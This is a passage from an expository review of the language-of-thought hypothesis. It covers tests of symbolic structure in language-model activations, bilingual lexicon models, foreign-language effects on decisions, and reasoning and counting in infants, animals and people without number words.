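They next examined seven language models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. They trained a separate program to reconstruct a sentence from the activation at the full stop after it. When they gave this program the equation's output instead, it reconstructed simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" perfectly. This shows that the activations contain the structure, but the models might never use it.

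To test whether a model does use it, the researchers gave GPT-OSS-20b six kinds of task: doing arithmetic, choosing the conclusions of syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. For all the text that varied between problems, they replaced the model's activations at every layer with values from the equations. With the best set of roles, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of normal on every task, and the largest gap was in arithmetic.

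McCoy and colleagues also changed single pieces of the structure. While the model was working on −2 + 3 × −4, which equals −14, they subtracted the numbers representing 3 in its role and added those representing 8 in the same role. The model should then answer −34. Edits of this kind succeeded 97.8 per cent of the time. In another test, they moved "polite" from the tourists to the economists in "The economists stopped the polite tourists". The average success rate across 31 kinds of edit was 90.3 per cent.

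A model could pass these tests by storing "doctor as subject" and "doctor as object" as two unrelated items. The researchers therefore refitted the equations without certain pairings of word and role, then tested them on sentences containing those pairings. If the model stored each pairing separately, the equations would do no better than chance, which is one in six with three missing pairings. For GPT-OSS-20b, the equations did much better than chance on every task except arithmetic.

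The study has important limits, starting with the fact that the researchers had to propose the roles themselves and fitted separate equations for each task and layer. They tested the full replacement on only one language model, using problems with fixed patterns. A good fit doesn't explain how the model builds these activations. Because some edits failed, the researchers conclude that the model only approximates a system of symbols.

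Apart from numbers and letters, the equations combined mostly English words, which matters for whether thought is independent of natural language. In the more complicated sentences, roles based on word order matched the activations at the full stop much better than grammatical roles did. So at least some of the structure may be a record of an English sentence, not a code that any language could share. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes a mechanism less tied to particular words. Early layers in the models convert tokens into abstract variables according to how the tokens are related, and later layers continue the pattern in those variables.

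Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could have this structure, so the 2026 results don't refute them. But the structure appeared in networks of several designs, none of them built to have it, so learning may explain what Fodor and Pylyshyn thought only built-in symbols could. That explanation is still incomplete. Earlier researchers found that networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may learn structured representations only for combinations in its training data, whereas people have no such trouble with a new word.

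### Many languages of thought

Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, defend a more modest version of Fodor's hypothesis. They accept that minds also use images, maps and other formats, and they list six features that make a representation language-like:

- It has separable parts, so "red" can be removed from "red dog" as it can't from a picture of one.
- Each part stays the same when its role changes.
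- It applies a predicate to a subject, giving something true or false.
- It has logical terms such as "not" and "or".
- It allows automatic inference.
- It can represent something abstract, such as a bottle of no particular shape.

No single feature is essential, but they predict that the features will tend to occur together.

Some of their evidence comes from vision. People who have briefly seen several objects may forget an object's colour but remember its orientation, or attribute one object's colour to another. This would be odd if they remembered a picture, in which colour and shape are inseparable. Some of these effects persist under verbal interference, so the separable parts are probably not English words.

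Quilty-Dunn and colleagues also criticise Smolensky's method because binding does not preserve the original elements. The experiments on GPT-OSS-20b weaken this criticism, since the researchers could usually replace a word or move it to another role with the expected result. This leaves Fodor and McLaughlin's demand that the word be a literal part of the whole, but it is unclear why a theory of thinking should require that.

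Several commentators think the evidence supports less than the full hypothesis. Carey (2023) argues that there is no good evidence that animals or children without language reason from "A or B" and "not A" to "B". If so, some of the six features occur without the logical ones. Chalmers, in *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, accepts structured representations, an idea he traces to Ockham, but rejects Fodor's further claim that thinking is computation on symbols. A mind could have structured representations without computing on symbols, as a network with Smolensky's sums might.

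The new version also gives up the idea that there must be only one Mentalese. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the possibility that infants, parrots and the adult visual system each use a different language of thought, with its own basic concepts and rules. Allowing for several languages makes the hypothesis easier to fit to the evidence but harder to refute.

### Thoughts as small programs

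The probabilistic language of thought treats a concept as a small program that a learner builds from basic operations. In one experiment, people learned made-up words from examples. One word, "wudsy", applied to the tallest object that was either blue or green. A model of the learner scores many possible programs, each by multiplying two numbers. One is higher for shorter programs, and the other is higher for programs that fit the examples.

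For example, suppose that each component halves a program's starting score, and that each example then multiplies the score by 0.9 if the program classifies it correctly and by 0.1 if not. "Blue" has one component and starts at 1/2. "Tallest that is blue or green" has four and starts at 1/16. After two examples that fit both programs, "blue" is still ahead by eight to one. If the next three examples all fit the longer program but only one fits "blue", the longer program moves ahead by about ten to one. The learner therefore prefers simple ideas but gives them up when the evidence requires it.

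In 2016 Steven Piantadosi and colleagues compared models of this kind with people's answers. Models that used only similarity to earlier examples did poorly. Those with built-in versions of "and", "or", "not" and "if" did better, and those that also had "all" and "some" did best. This is evidence for logical structure in people's thinking, but not for Mentalese in particular, since the participants could have stated the rule to themselves in English.

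These models also give a milder version of Fodor's view of learning. The learner can express "wudsy" before meeting the word, as Fodor said, but only because a few basic operations can produce it, so nobody needs to be born with a separate concept for each word. This account works well for concepts that have definitions, but it is harder to see which short program would pick out all carburettors and nothing else, let alone all games or jokes.

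A study of geometric shapes gives better evidence that such a code need not be a natural language. Himba adults, who had no formal education and no words for the shapes, were asked to find the odd one out in a group, as were French adults and kindergarteners. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues report that a model that listed each shape's geometric properties matched people's performance better than the neural networks of the time did. The Himba could still have used everyday words such as "slanted", but they did not need a name for a shape to notice that it was different.

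## How bilinguals connect two vocabularies to meaning

Fodor's argument about word learning concerned children learning their first language, who have no word from another language to link a new word to. An English speaker learning the French word "vert" already knows the word "green", and might link "vert" either to that word or directly to the concept of green. Someone who thinks in English sentences would presumably have to translate "vert" into English before thinking about its meaning.

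In 1953, the linguist Uriel Weinreich described three ways a bilingual's words might connect to meaning. A bilingual might have one meaning for the English "book" and another for the Russian "kniga". Both words might share a single meaning. Or "kniga" might stand for the word "book", so that the speaker could reach the meaning only through English. Later psychologists distinguished a word's form, its sound or spelling, from its meaning. De Groot and Barry (1992) suggest in *The multilingual community* that Weinreich may have accepted this distinction without stating it.

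That distinction helps explain some early results that seemed to conflict. People decide faster that a string of letters is a real word if they have seen the word shortly before. Kirsner, Smith and colleagues (1984) note in *The bilingual lexicon* that for bilinguals in English and Hindi, this worked only when the word was repeated in the same language. This seems to suggest two separate stores. But people also recognise "nurse" faster after reading "doctor", and bilinguals often do so even when the two words are in different languages. Repeating a word mainly helps people recognise its form, and the Hindi and English forms have nothing in common. Reading "doctor" helps people recognise "nurse" because the meanings are related. So bilinguals may store the word forms of their two languages separately but connect them to the same concepts.

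### Pictures and translations

*Lexical and conceptual representation in beginning and proficient bilinguals* (Potter, So and colleagues, 1984) tested two hypotheses by comparing how quickly bilinguals name pictures in their second language and translate words into it. To name a picture, a person must first recognize what it shows. If second-language words attach to first-language words, an American naming a picture of a chair in French has to go from the concept to "chair" and then to "chaise". Translating the written word "chair" into French should be faster, because it starts from the English word. If both vocabularies connect directly to concepts, both tasks pass through the concept of a chair and should take about the same time.

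Potter and colleagues tested proficient Chinese-English bilinguals and American high school students who were not fluent in French. In both groups, naming pictures in the second language took about as long as translating words into it. The researchers found no sign of a direct link between equivalent words in the two languages, even among the students.

The students may already have known too much French to count as beginners. In 1989 Hsuan-Chih Chen and Yuen-Sum Leung tested people at earlier stages. Adult beginners translated faster than they named pictures, as expected if they reached the new words through their first language. Child beginners named pictures faster, and proficient bilinguals did both equally fast. The first connection seems to depend on whether a person learns the word from a vocabulary list or from a picture book, and practice then seems to let the person connect the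 word directly to its meaning.

### Kroll and Stewart's model

In 1994 Judith Kroll and Erika Stewart combined the two hypotheses in the Revised Hierarchical Model. It has one store of concepts and a separate store of words for each language. First-language words have strong links to concepts, while second-language words have weak ones that grow with practice. Because learners often memorise "vert" as the French for "green", the model also has a strong link from the second-language word to the first-language word, and a weaker one the other way. It therefore predicts that people translate into their second language through concepts, and into their first language mostly through a faster, direct link between the words.

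Kroll and Stewart tested whether bilinguals use concepts when they translate. They had fluent Dutch-English bilinguals translate lists of words aloud, some grouped by category, such as fruits, and others mixed. Grouping should slow down a person who is using concepts, because thinking of an apple also brings pears and plums to mind, and their names compete. Grouping did slow translation from Dutch into English, but it made no reliable difference to translation from English into Dutch, which was faster overall.

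Sholl, Sankaranarayanan and Kroll (1995) found a similar asymmetry in *Transfer Between Picture Naming and Translation*. They had English-Spanish bilinguals name pictures and then translate words, some of which stood for things they had just named. Naming the pictures helped them translate those words into their second language but not into their first. This fits the model, though first-language words may come so easily that practice helps little.

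Other experiments soon found that meaning affects translation in both directions. La Heij, Hooglander and colleagues (1996), in *Nonverbal Context Effects in Forward and Backward Word Translation*, showed each word together with a colour or a picture. A related picture affected translation into the first language at least as much as translation into the second, whereas it should have had less effect if people translated into their first language without using meaning. De Groot, Dannenburg and van Hell (1994), in *Forward and Backward Word Translation by Bilinguals*, also found that a word's meaning affected translation into the first language, and that the two directions generally differed little.

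Wu and Juffs (2018), in *Revisiting the Revised Hierarchical Model*, proposed another explanation for the original category result. They suggested that grouping words by category makes each word easier to understand, since seeing "apple" prepares a reader for "pear", but also makes its translation harder to pick out from competitors. In translation into the first language, the two effects might cancel. To isolate understanding, they showed Chinese speakers pairs of English words and asked which thing was bigger. With enough trials, grouping the words by category made people faster, as the proposal predicts. Native English speakers showed the same benefit in English, so something else must explain why the effects don't cancel when people translate out of their first language. Perhaps second-language words suffer more from competition because they are harder to retrieve, but the experiment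 didn't measure that.

Nor are people always faster in the direction that the model predicts. *The effect of representational preference on second language lexical access* reports average times, in milliseconds, for people who learned their second language late. It divided them by whether they preferred to represent things in words, in images or in both:

| Preference | New words, into second language | New words, into first language | Familiar words, into second language | Familiar words, into first language |
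|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 741 | 841 | 551 | 609 |
| Images | 1,007 | 1,065 | 610 | 594 |
| Both | 1,062 | 1,156 | 699 | 692 |

With new words, where the model expects the word-to-word route to matter most, all three groups were slower when translating into their first language. But speed is an imperfect guide to the route, because a learner may be slow to recognise a new foreign word whichever route follows. Brain imaging is hard to interpret for a similar reason. *Translation direction and word familiarity in word translation* reports that advanced Japanese learners of English showed more activity in two frontal areas, associated with handling several tasks and switching languages, when translating into English. This may just mean that translating into English was harder, since they showed no increase in Broca's area, where the model's supporters might expect one if that direction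 involved more processing of meaning.

Brysbaert and Duyck (2010), in *Is it time to leave behind the Revised Hierarchical Model*, argued for abandoning the model. They thought second-language words have stronger links to meaning than the model allows, and there is little evidence for two separate stores of words. Bilinguals don't seem able to switch one vocabulary off. In a 1999 experiment by Michael Spivey and Viorica Marian, Russian-English bilinguals told in Russian to move a stamp ("marku") often glanced at a marker pen, because the English word "marker" sounds similar. Brysbaert and Duyck preferred to start from computer models in which the words of both languages compete in a single system.

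In *The Revised Hierarchical Model* (2010), Kroll, Van Hell and colleagues accepted that the model needed revision. But they replied to critics that models of how people recognise words cannot by themselves explain how a learner connects a new word to a meaning, the problem their model addressed. In *Models as hypothesis generators and models as roadmaps* (2010), the critics Brysbaert, Verreyt and Duyck responded by counting citations, and found that researchers had used the model as often to study word recognition as to study speaking.

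This dispute is about how people access concepts. Even the Revised Hierarchical Model, which gives words a larger role than its rival does, has a single store of concepts for both languages. That is a problem for the view that a French-English bilingual has separate French and English concepts. It is less of a problem for the medium claim, because the experiments mostly use single words for familiar things. A person could have one concept of a chair and still need sentences to plan where to put the chairs at a wedding.

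### One language predicting the other in the brain

In 2014 João Correia and colleagues looked for shared meanings in brain activity. Ten Dutch speakers proficient in English listened in a scanner to the names of four animals in both languages, including "horse" and "paard". Three speakers recorded each word. The researchers trained a decoder, a program that learns to tell patterns apart, to distinguish brain responses to two of the animal names in one language. They then tested it on the names of the same two animals in the other language, where guessing would be right half the time.

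The decoder did better than chance in a few small regions. One was in the left anterior temporal lobe, toward the front of the side of the brain, where damage often makes people lose knowledge of what things are. Within one language, a decoder could distinguish words over much more of the brain because it could also use their sounds. The Dutch and English words in each of the four pairs sound different, and all of them name animals, so the decoder must have picked up something more specific than "this is an animal".

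It is less certain what the decoder picked up. A Dutch speaker who hears "horse" may silently think "paard", and the decoder would then be comparing Dutch with Dutch. A 2007 study by Guillaume Thierry and Yan Jing Wu makes this plausible. They asked Chinese-English bilinguals whether pairs of English words were related in meaning. Some pairs, such as "train" and "ham", have Chinese translations that share a character. The shared character changed the participants' brain responses, although they saw only English and didn't notice the pattern. Correia's participants might also have pictured a horse each time, which would fit the decoder's success in visual areas. A mental picture would be independent of both languages, but its format would differ from that of the abstract concepts in Potter's hypothesis.

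In a 2025 study, Catherine Chen and colleagues used stories instead of single words. Six people fluent in Chinese and English read several hours of stories in both languages while a scanner recorded their brain activity. For each language, the researchers fitted equations that predicted the activity of each small piece of the brain's surface from the meanings of the words, represented as word embeddings. They tested the equations by correlating predicted activity with recorded activity. The equations for the two languages were largely alike, so a region that responded to a given kind of meaning in English tended to respond to it in Chinese.

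Chen and colleagues found small, systematic differences between bilinguals' two languages in which meanings each brain region responded to most. For example, a region might respond to words about both people and places, but slightly more to words about people in one language and words about places in the other. The researchers conclude that the two languages share representations of meaning, which each language modulates.

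A reader could show such a shift while having a single concept of a place. In a 2013 study from the same laboratory, people watched films while looking for either humans or vehicles, and their brain responses shifted towards whatever they were looking for. That is no reason to think that their concept of a car changed when they were looking for people. Reading in Chinese may likewise direct attention to different parts of a story, or take more or less effort. The shifts may also come from the embeddings, which reflect how writers use words in each language. Thompson and colleagues found that this use differs even for common words. Six readers are enough to show that the shifts exist in these people, but not to separate these causes.

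### Translations that only partly match

Annette de Groot proposed in 1992 that a word's meaning is a bundle of features, and that a word and its translation share some, but not always all, of those features. The English "apple" and the Dutch "appel" share nearly all of theirs, while the English "mind" and the German "Geist" share fewer. Her proposal would explain a result from 1998, when she and Janet van Hell asked Dutch-English bilinguals what came to mind when they read words in each language. The bilinguals' answers in the two languages were more often translations of each other for concrete words than for abstract ones. Brysbaert and Duyck cited features specific to one language as evidence against Kroll and Stewart's model, which gives equivalent words one undivided concept.

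Even the names of concrete things like household objects match only partly across languages. In 1999 Barbara Malt and colleagues showed 60 containers, such as bottles and jars, to speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese. The three groups grouped the containers quite differently by name, but agreed much more closely when they sorted them by overall similarity. Spanish and English speakers may therefore see the same resemblances among containers but apply names to them differently.

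Bilinguals learn two sets of boundaries between word meanings, and they often compromise between them. Eef Ameel and colleagues (2005) found that people in Belgium who grew up with Dutch and French used the two languages' container names in more similar ways than monolingual speakers of each language did. Learners who start later may never fully acquire the new boundaries. Malt and Steven Sloman reported in 2003 that even non-native speakers with long experience of English in the United States named some objects differently from native speakers.

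Colour offers a test that doesn't depend on naming. In 2010 Panos Athanasopoulos and colleagues followed up the finding that Greek speakers' brains respond strongly to a change between light and dark blue. They compared Greeks who had spent a short time in Britain with Greeks who had been there longer. The longer-stay group distinguished less between the two blues, which made them more like English speakers. But the study didn't measure the same people twice, and the doubts about small samples and flexible analysis in the original study apply here too.

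Learning a second language can change how people describe emotions in their first language. Russian speakers usually describe an emotion with a verb, as something a person does, while English speakers tend to use an adjective for a state the person is in. Aneta Pavlenko found in 2002 that Russians who had moved to the United States as adults sometimes used the English pattern when they retold a short film in Russian. Their Russian had changed, but it is harder to tell whether their concept of being upset had changed too, because the evidence comes only from how they talked.

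The best evidence that one person's categories can change comes from an experiment on how people classify motion. Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2015) showed people a clip such as a woman walking towards a car without reaching it, and asked whether it was more like a clip in which someone reaches a goal or one in which nobody does. German speakers chose the clip with the goal reached about 40 per cent of the time, and English speakers about 25 per cent. English marks an action as ongoing ("is walking"), which German grammar doesn't require, so German speakers may pay more attention to where the action ends. German-English bilinguals then did the task while repeating numbers aloud. They chose like German speakers when the numbers were in English, but their choices shifted towards the English pattern when the numbers switched to German.

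As with the Russian blues, blocking the words removed their influence. The bilinguals probably had both ways of grouping the clips available all along, and whichever language wasn't blocked influenced their choice. Either kind of clip is a reasonable match, so a small influence would be enough. If they had instead held one German concept of motion and one English one, fixed by years of practice, they shouldn't have switched between them halfway through an experiment.

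### Deciding in a foreign language

In 2012 Boaz Keysar, Sayuri Hayakawa and Sun Gyu An reported that using a foreign language can change people's decisions about the same problem. They gave 121 American students of Japanese a choice between two medicines for a disease that would otherwise kill 600,000 people. The first would save 200,000 for certain, and the second had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Some participants instead read that 400,000 would die with the first medicine, which is the same outcome.

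In English, nearly 80 per cent chose the certain option when outcomes were described as lives saved, but only 47 per cent did when they were described as deaths. In Japanese, about 40 per cent chose it with either description. The researchers found the same pattern among Koreans using English and English speakers using French. In another experiment, students could repeatedly bet a dollar on a coin toss, either winning $1.50 or losing the dollar. They accepted 54 per cent of these favourable bets in English, their first language, and 71 per cent in Spanish.

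Moral choices also change in a foreign language. Albert Costa and colleagues (2014) asked people whether they would push a man off a footbridge to stop a tram that was about to kill five others. In their first experiment, 20 per cent said yes in their native language and 33 per cent in a foreign one.

Some of these results could arise if people understood the foreign text badly and chose at random, but others don't fit that explanation. Random choices would come out near 50 per cent however the medicines were described, and would also raise the number willing to push the man. But the students who bet in Spanish moved away from 50 per cent, so they can't have been choosing by chance. Costa's group also used a milder dilemma, in which a person diverts the tram with a switch. About four in five people accepted this in either language, though confusion should have lowered the number.

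Another possibility is that a foreign language carries less feeling. People learn their first language among family, but may learn a later one in a classroom. Catherine Harris and colleagues found in 2003 that Turkish speakers' skin reacted more strongly to childhood reprimands such as "Shame on you!" in Turkish than in English. A third explanation is that a foreign language takes effort and so makes people think more carefully. Hayakawa and colleagues (2017) used moral dilemmas to try to separate these two explanations. They found that people using a foreign language gave less weight to rules against harm, but did not become more concerned with the best outcome. This fits reduced feeling better than more careful thought. Studies by Costa's group and others support the same conclusion, since using a foreign language did not help people answer trick questions that have a tempting wrong answer.

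Meta-analyses by Francesca Circi and colleagues (2021) and by Nicola Del Maschio and colleagues (2022) pooled these experiments and found a modest average effect on risky and moral choices. The effect varies a good deal with the type of problem and the participants.

None of the explanations requires the students to have had one concept of death in English and another in Japanese. They could have understood the same facts in both languages and minded them less in Japanese. The effect supports the influence claim, though not in the form Whorf proposed. It appears in Americans using Japanese and in Koreans using English, so it depends on the language being foreign to the speaker, not on how the language divides up the world.

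### What "thinking in" a language means

Many bilinguals say they think in one language at work and another at home, or that they began to think in a new language after some years abroad. These reports usually describe inner speech, so even accurate ones don't establish whether the bilinguals reason in those sentences or the sentences only accompany their reasoning.

What bilinguals report in each language may also reflect which memories are easiest to recall. Viorica Marian and Ulric Neisser (2000) interviewed Russian-English bilinguals who had emigrated to the United States when young. The participants recalled more events from their Russian-speaking years when interviewed in Russian, and more from later years when interviewed in English. They could still recall the memories in either language, and could describe a Moscow birthday in English, but the language of the conversation influenced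 which memories came to mind.

Measuring how changing languages affects people's performance is a better test than asking them. Stanislas Dehaene, Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues (1999) taught Russian-English bilinguals new sums in one language and tested them in both. People gave exact answers more slowly in the language they hadn't practised in, which suggests that they had stored the sums partly as words. When they only had to choose which of two numbers was closer to the answer, they were just as fast in the other language. The same person can therefore do some arithmetic in Russian and some in neither language, and might not notice the difference.

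## Thought before and without language: infants, animals and people without number words

Bilinguals can show whether a thought depends on one particular language, but infants, animals and people who grew up without a language offer a more direct test of whether thinking needs language at all. They can't describe their thoughts in words, so researchers have to infer those thoughts from behaviour, and most of the disputes are about these inferences.

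### Tight fits and loose fits

Korean speakers can use one verb for putting a ring on a finger and an earphone in an ear, because both fit tightly. English speakers say "on" for the ring and "in" for the earphone, and neither word indicates how tight the fit is. If children learn such categories from words, a baby in an English-speaking home should have no category of tight fit.

*Conceptual precursors to language* (Hespos and Spelke, 2004) tested whether five-month-olds notice the difference between a tight fit and a loose one. The babies watched cylinders go into containers with the same kind of fit until they got bored. When the fit changed, they looked for longer again. American college students failed to notice the change, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Which comes first, language or thought?* (2004).

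Babies can also apply this distinction across different kinds of event. *To generalize or not to generalize* reports that five-month-olds who had become used to tight or loose covers noticed a change of fit when objects were then put inside containers. Babies who had first watched a visually similar event, in which one object only hid another from view, did not notice the change. Five-month-olds therefore seem to have something like a reusable concept of fit, which counts against the acquisition claim in this case.

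Korean children still have to learn how to use their language's fit words, which do not simply label the babies' category. Chang, Choi and Ko (2015), in *Why loose rings can be tight*, found that Korean speakers choose these words partly by the kind of object. English speakers keep the distinction between tight and loose fit as adults. Ji and Scholl (2026), in *‘Tight-fitting’ vs. ‘Loose-fitting’ as a visual primitive for event perception*, showed English-speaking adults pairs of short animations and asked whether the two were identical. The adults were much better at noticing a change from tight to loose than a change between two tight fits or two loose ones, even though the changes within a category were physically larger. English may lead its speakers to ignore fit when they compare events, but they can still see it, just as they can see the difference between light and dark blue while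 calling both "blue".

### What a longer look means

A baby who looks longer after a change has noticed some difference, but it may not be the one the researchers are studying. Other experiments test whether babies are surprised, for example by a ball that rolls off a platform and hovers. A hovering ball is also a new sight, so critics suspect that babies are responding only to novelty.

Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, pooled 76 studies of 1,899 infants to separate the effect of novelty from the effect of surprise. On average, infants looked 1.7 seconds longer at a new but unsurprising event than at the familiar one before it, and 2.1 seconds longer at an event that should surprise them than at the unsurprising one. The effect of novelty depended on how thoroughly the babies had got used to the scene,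 while the effect of surprise depended on their age, so surprise is probably not just novelty. There were some signs that studies finding no effect of surprise had gone unpublished, in which case the true effect is smaller.

We can infer little about any one study or baby from averages of this kind. In Dunn and Bremner (2016), *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, six-month-olds looked longer both when a new object appeared and when the experimenters secretly swapped one object for another, so looking time alone could not distinguish surprise from a response to novelty. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, review a decade of large replications. Babies' preference for the sing-song speech that adults use with them was replicated across 67 laboratories, but a reported preference for helpful characters did not appear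 in a study by 37 laboratories. They also note that a baby who responds strongly one day may not do so the next.

### Whether infants have a concept of "or"

Someone who knows that the keys are in the coat or the bag, and finds that they aren't in the coat, concludes that they are in the bag. This inference seems to need the concepts "or" and "not". Neither corresponds to anything visible, so a baby could not learn them just by watching, as it might learn the concept of a tight fit.

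In *Precursors of logical reasoning in preverbal human infants* (2018), Cesana-Arlotti, Martín and colleagues showed films to babies of 12 and 19 months. In one version, an umbrella and a doll with identical tops disappear behind a screen. A cup scoops up one of them, leaving only the top visible. The umbrella then comes out and goes back, so the doll must be in the cup. Finally, either the umbrella comes out again or, impossibly, the doll does. The 12-month-olds looked at the impossible ending for 6.1 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 for the possible one.

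The researchers also measured how the babies reacted when the umbrella first came out, which was when they could work out what was in the cup. Their pupils widened more than those of babies who had already seen which object the cup took, and they shifted their gaze from the umbrella to the cup in 71 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent.

Jasbi, Bohn and colleagues (2019), in *Comment on Cesana-Arlotti et al. (2018)*, offer a simpler explanation. In their account, a baby remembers that there was one umbrella and one doll but loses track of which is where. When the baby sees the umbrella, it matches the remaining object to the remaining place. It never considers that the cup might hold the umbrella, so it needs no concept of "or". Jasbi and colleagues add that the difference in gaze was not significant for the 12-month-olds alone.

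Even if Jasbi and colleagues are right, babies with very little language worked out something they had not seen. That is evidence against the medium claim if it is meant to cover all inference, though it leaves open whether the concept of "or" depends on words.

Tasks that babies can't solve by matching leftovers suggest that reasoning by elimination develops later. Feiman, Mody and Carey (2022), in *The development of reasoning by exclusion in infancy*, hid an object in one of two containers and showed infants that the other was empty. Infants failed at 15 months, succeeded inconsistently at 17 and succeeded reliably by 20. But a child can pass this test by avoiding the empty container. To avoid this problem, Mody and Carey (2016), in *The emergence of reasoning by the disjunctive syllogism in early childhood*, used two pairs of cups with one sticker in each pair. If one cup is empty, its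 partner must contain a sticker, while each cup in the other pair only might. Children aged three to five favoured the certain cup, but two-and-a-half-year-olds did not.

Younger children may treat a guess as a fact. In *Minimal representations of possibility at age 3*, Leahy, Huemer and colleagues (2022) put one coin in a single chest and another in one of a pair of chests. A child who wants a coin should choose the single chest, but three-year-olds did so only about 60 per cent of the time. When they could throw one chest away and keep the contents of the rest, they threw away one of the pair in 89 per cent of trials. In a further study, children who had thrown away one of the pair then chose between the other one and the single chest. They chose the single chest only 51 per cent of the time, as if they were certain that both held a coin. One boy explained that a coin had gone into the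 single chest and another into one of the pair, so he would throw away the other chest of the pair.

Newer studies disagree about when this changes. When Leahy and colleagues repeated a four-container experiment in which two-year-olds had done well, the success disappeared with more trials or with three containers (*Do older 2-year-olds deploy explicit possibility concepts in action planning?*, 2026). But Cesana-Arlotti and Halberda found in *A Continuity in Logical Development* (2024) that children aged about two to three systematically considered and rejected alternatives when they learned words, learned about a person or worked out who had won a race. In *Three-Year-Old Children Can Reason via Disjunctive Syllogism*, 73 children reliably chose the gumball machine that had to produce the gumball they wanted over one that only might. Evidence that three-year-olds reason by elimination is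 now fairly good, but the evidence from 12-month-olds still has a simpler explanation.

Late success would not show that words supply the concept, because children's memory and attention improve over the same years. Having the word is not enough, since many two- and three-year-olds already say "maybe" but, as Leahy and colleagues note, don't seem to understand such words as adults do until after they turn four. Practice without words may even help children understand "or". In *Logical thought and logical words* (2026), three-year-olds heard that a hidden object was, for example, "the car or the ball", when there were three objects it could have been. Children who had just practised elimination with pictures named one of the two mentioned objects 89 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for children whose practice didn't require elimination. Guessing would give 67 per cent.

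### Same and different in bees and apes

Some animals respond to relations as abstract as sameness, though Davidson denied that creatures without speech have thoughts at all. In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained honeybees in a Y-shaped maze. A bee saw a colour at the entrance and found sugar water if it then flew down the arm with the same colour. Bees trained on colours could then match black-and-white patterns, and bees trained on smells could match colours, which they could not have done by memorising particular colours or smells.

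Bees that learn to match stimuli in a maze may still not have a concept of sameness. In 2018 Alex Cope and colleagues built a simple model of part of the bee brain in which cells respond less to anything they have just responded to. The model bee could match by flying towards whatever produced the weaker response. This signal is useful in the maze, but it could not help a bee judge whether two other bees had found the same flower.

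Matching pairs to pairs is harder to explain by familiarity. An animal that sees two identical shoes has to choose two identical cups over a cup and a ball. In 1997 Roger Thompson and colleagues reported that chimpanzees with no language training could do this if they had learned to associate plastic tokens with the relations "same" and "different". This fits a broad version of the acquisition claim, in which symbols of any kind provide the concept. But in 2011, 6 of 29 baboons learned a similar task without tokens after long training, so symbols may only make the relation easier to notice. The baboons might also have compared how varied each pair looked, which would not require thinking about sameness.

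Chimpanzees choose much as young children do when one container certainly holds food and others only might. In a study cited by Leahy and colleagues (2022), chimpanzees chose the certain container 51 per cent of the time. Yet *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* describes chimpanzees that kept two containers within reach while they searched, but only when they had not seen where the food went. An ape that treated its first guess as a fact would have no reason to keep a second container within reach.

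### Counting without number words

The best case for the acquisition claim is the concept of exact numbers above about four. Infants and many animals can keep track of one to three objects and roughly estimate larger quantities, but neither ability lets them reliably tell seven from eight.

The Pirahã, who live in the Brazilian Amazon, have no sequence of words for counting. In 2004 the psychologist Peter Gordon put down groups of objects and asked a few Pirahã adults to lay out the same number of batteries. They were accurate with two or three, but their answers for larger groups were approximate, and the errors grew with the size of the group. Gordon thought the language had words for roughly "one", "two" and "many".

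Michael Frank and colleagues (2008) found that Pirahã may not even have a word for exactly one. When they removed spools of thread one at a time from a group of ten and asked Pirahã speakers to describe what was left, speakers used the word Gordon had translated as "one" for as many as six spools. *Numeral Systems Across Languages Support Efficient Communication* points out that Gordon had not tried counting down. Frank's group then asked people to match a row of spools with balloons. People made almost no mistakes when they could put a balloon beside each spool, but did worse when the experimenter hid the spools or dropped nuts one by one into a can. Frank and colleagues concluded that number words are a technology for remembering and comparing quantities, not a requirement for understanding that two groups are exactly equal.

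Caleb Everett and Keren Madora (2012) disputed this after testing Pirahã in another village, who made mistakes with more than three objects even when they could pair them. Everett and Madora suggested that Frank's participants had benefited from earlier lessons with invented number words. Even perfect matching would not show that someone has a concept of seven, because a person can give every guest a cup without knowing how many guests there are.

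The failures with hidden objects don't prove that the concept is missing either. In 2012 Frank and colleagues gave similar tasks to English speakers while occupying their inner speech, and the speakers resorted to estimates much as the Pirahã had. They certainly had a concept of seven, but they could not use the word "seven" to record what they saw.

Differences between Pirahã and American life might also explain some of the results. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues (2011) avoided most of this problem by studying four deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a spoken or signed language. Such people are called homesigners because they communicate with their families in gestures of their own. These four had jobs, used money and lived among people who could count. They held up fingers to show how many things they had seen, but for more than three things the number of fingers was often only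 approximately right. They made similar errors when they matched groups of objects or copied a series of taps on the fist. Hearing Nicaraguans who had never been to school and deaf people who had learned American Sign Language did much better.

The homesigners could use their ten fingers as symbols, but still did not use them exactly. They lacked the kind of memorised counting list that Carey's account starts from. But they also lacked a language, which may have affected more than counting. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* (2025) found that deaf and hard-of-hearing children who came late to a first language had difficulty even with very small quantities, which should not require number words.

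The Tsimane' of Bolivia speak a language with words for large numbers, but some adults can count much further than others, which allows a comparison within one language. Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi tested 30 adults on matching tasks and estimated the point at which each person switched from exact answers to approximate ones. According to the summary in *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*, people who could count to about 20 seemed to start estimating when quantities exceeded their own highest number. People who could count past 40 stayed exact for longer. Being good with quantities might help people learn to count further, but that doesn't easily explain why the limit on counting was also a limit on exact matching.

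The main evidence against a need for number words comes from Aboriginal children in northern Australia who spoke Warlpiri or Anindilyakwa, neither of which has words for larger exact numbers. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* reports that Brian Butterworth and colleagues found them as accurate as English-speaking children in Melbourne. The Aboriginal children often remembered how the objects were arranged, which the Melbourne children rarely did. A child who remembers a pattern of seven counters can give the right answer without having a concept of seven that applies equally to counters and taps.

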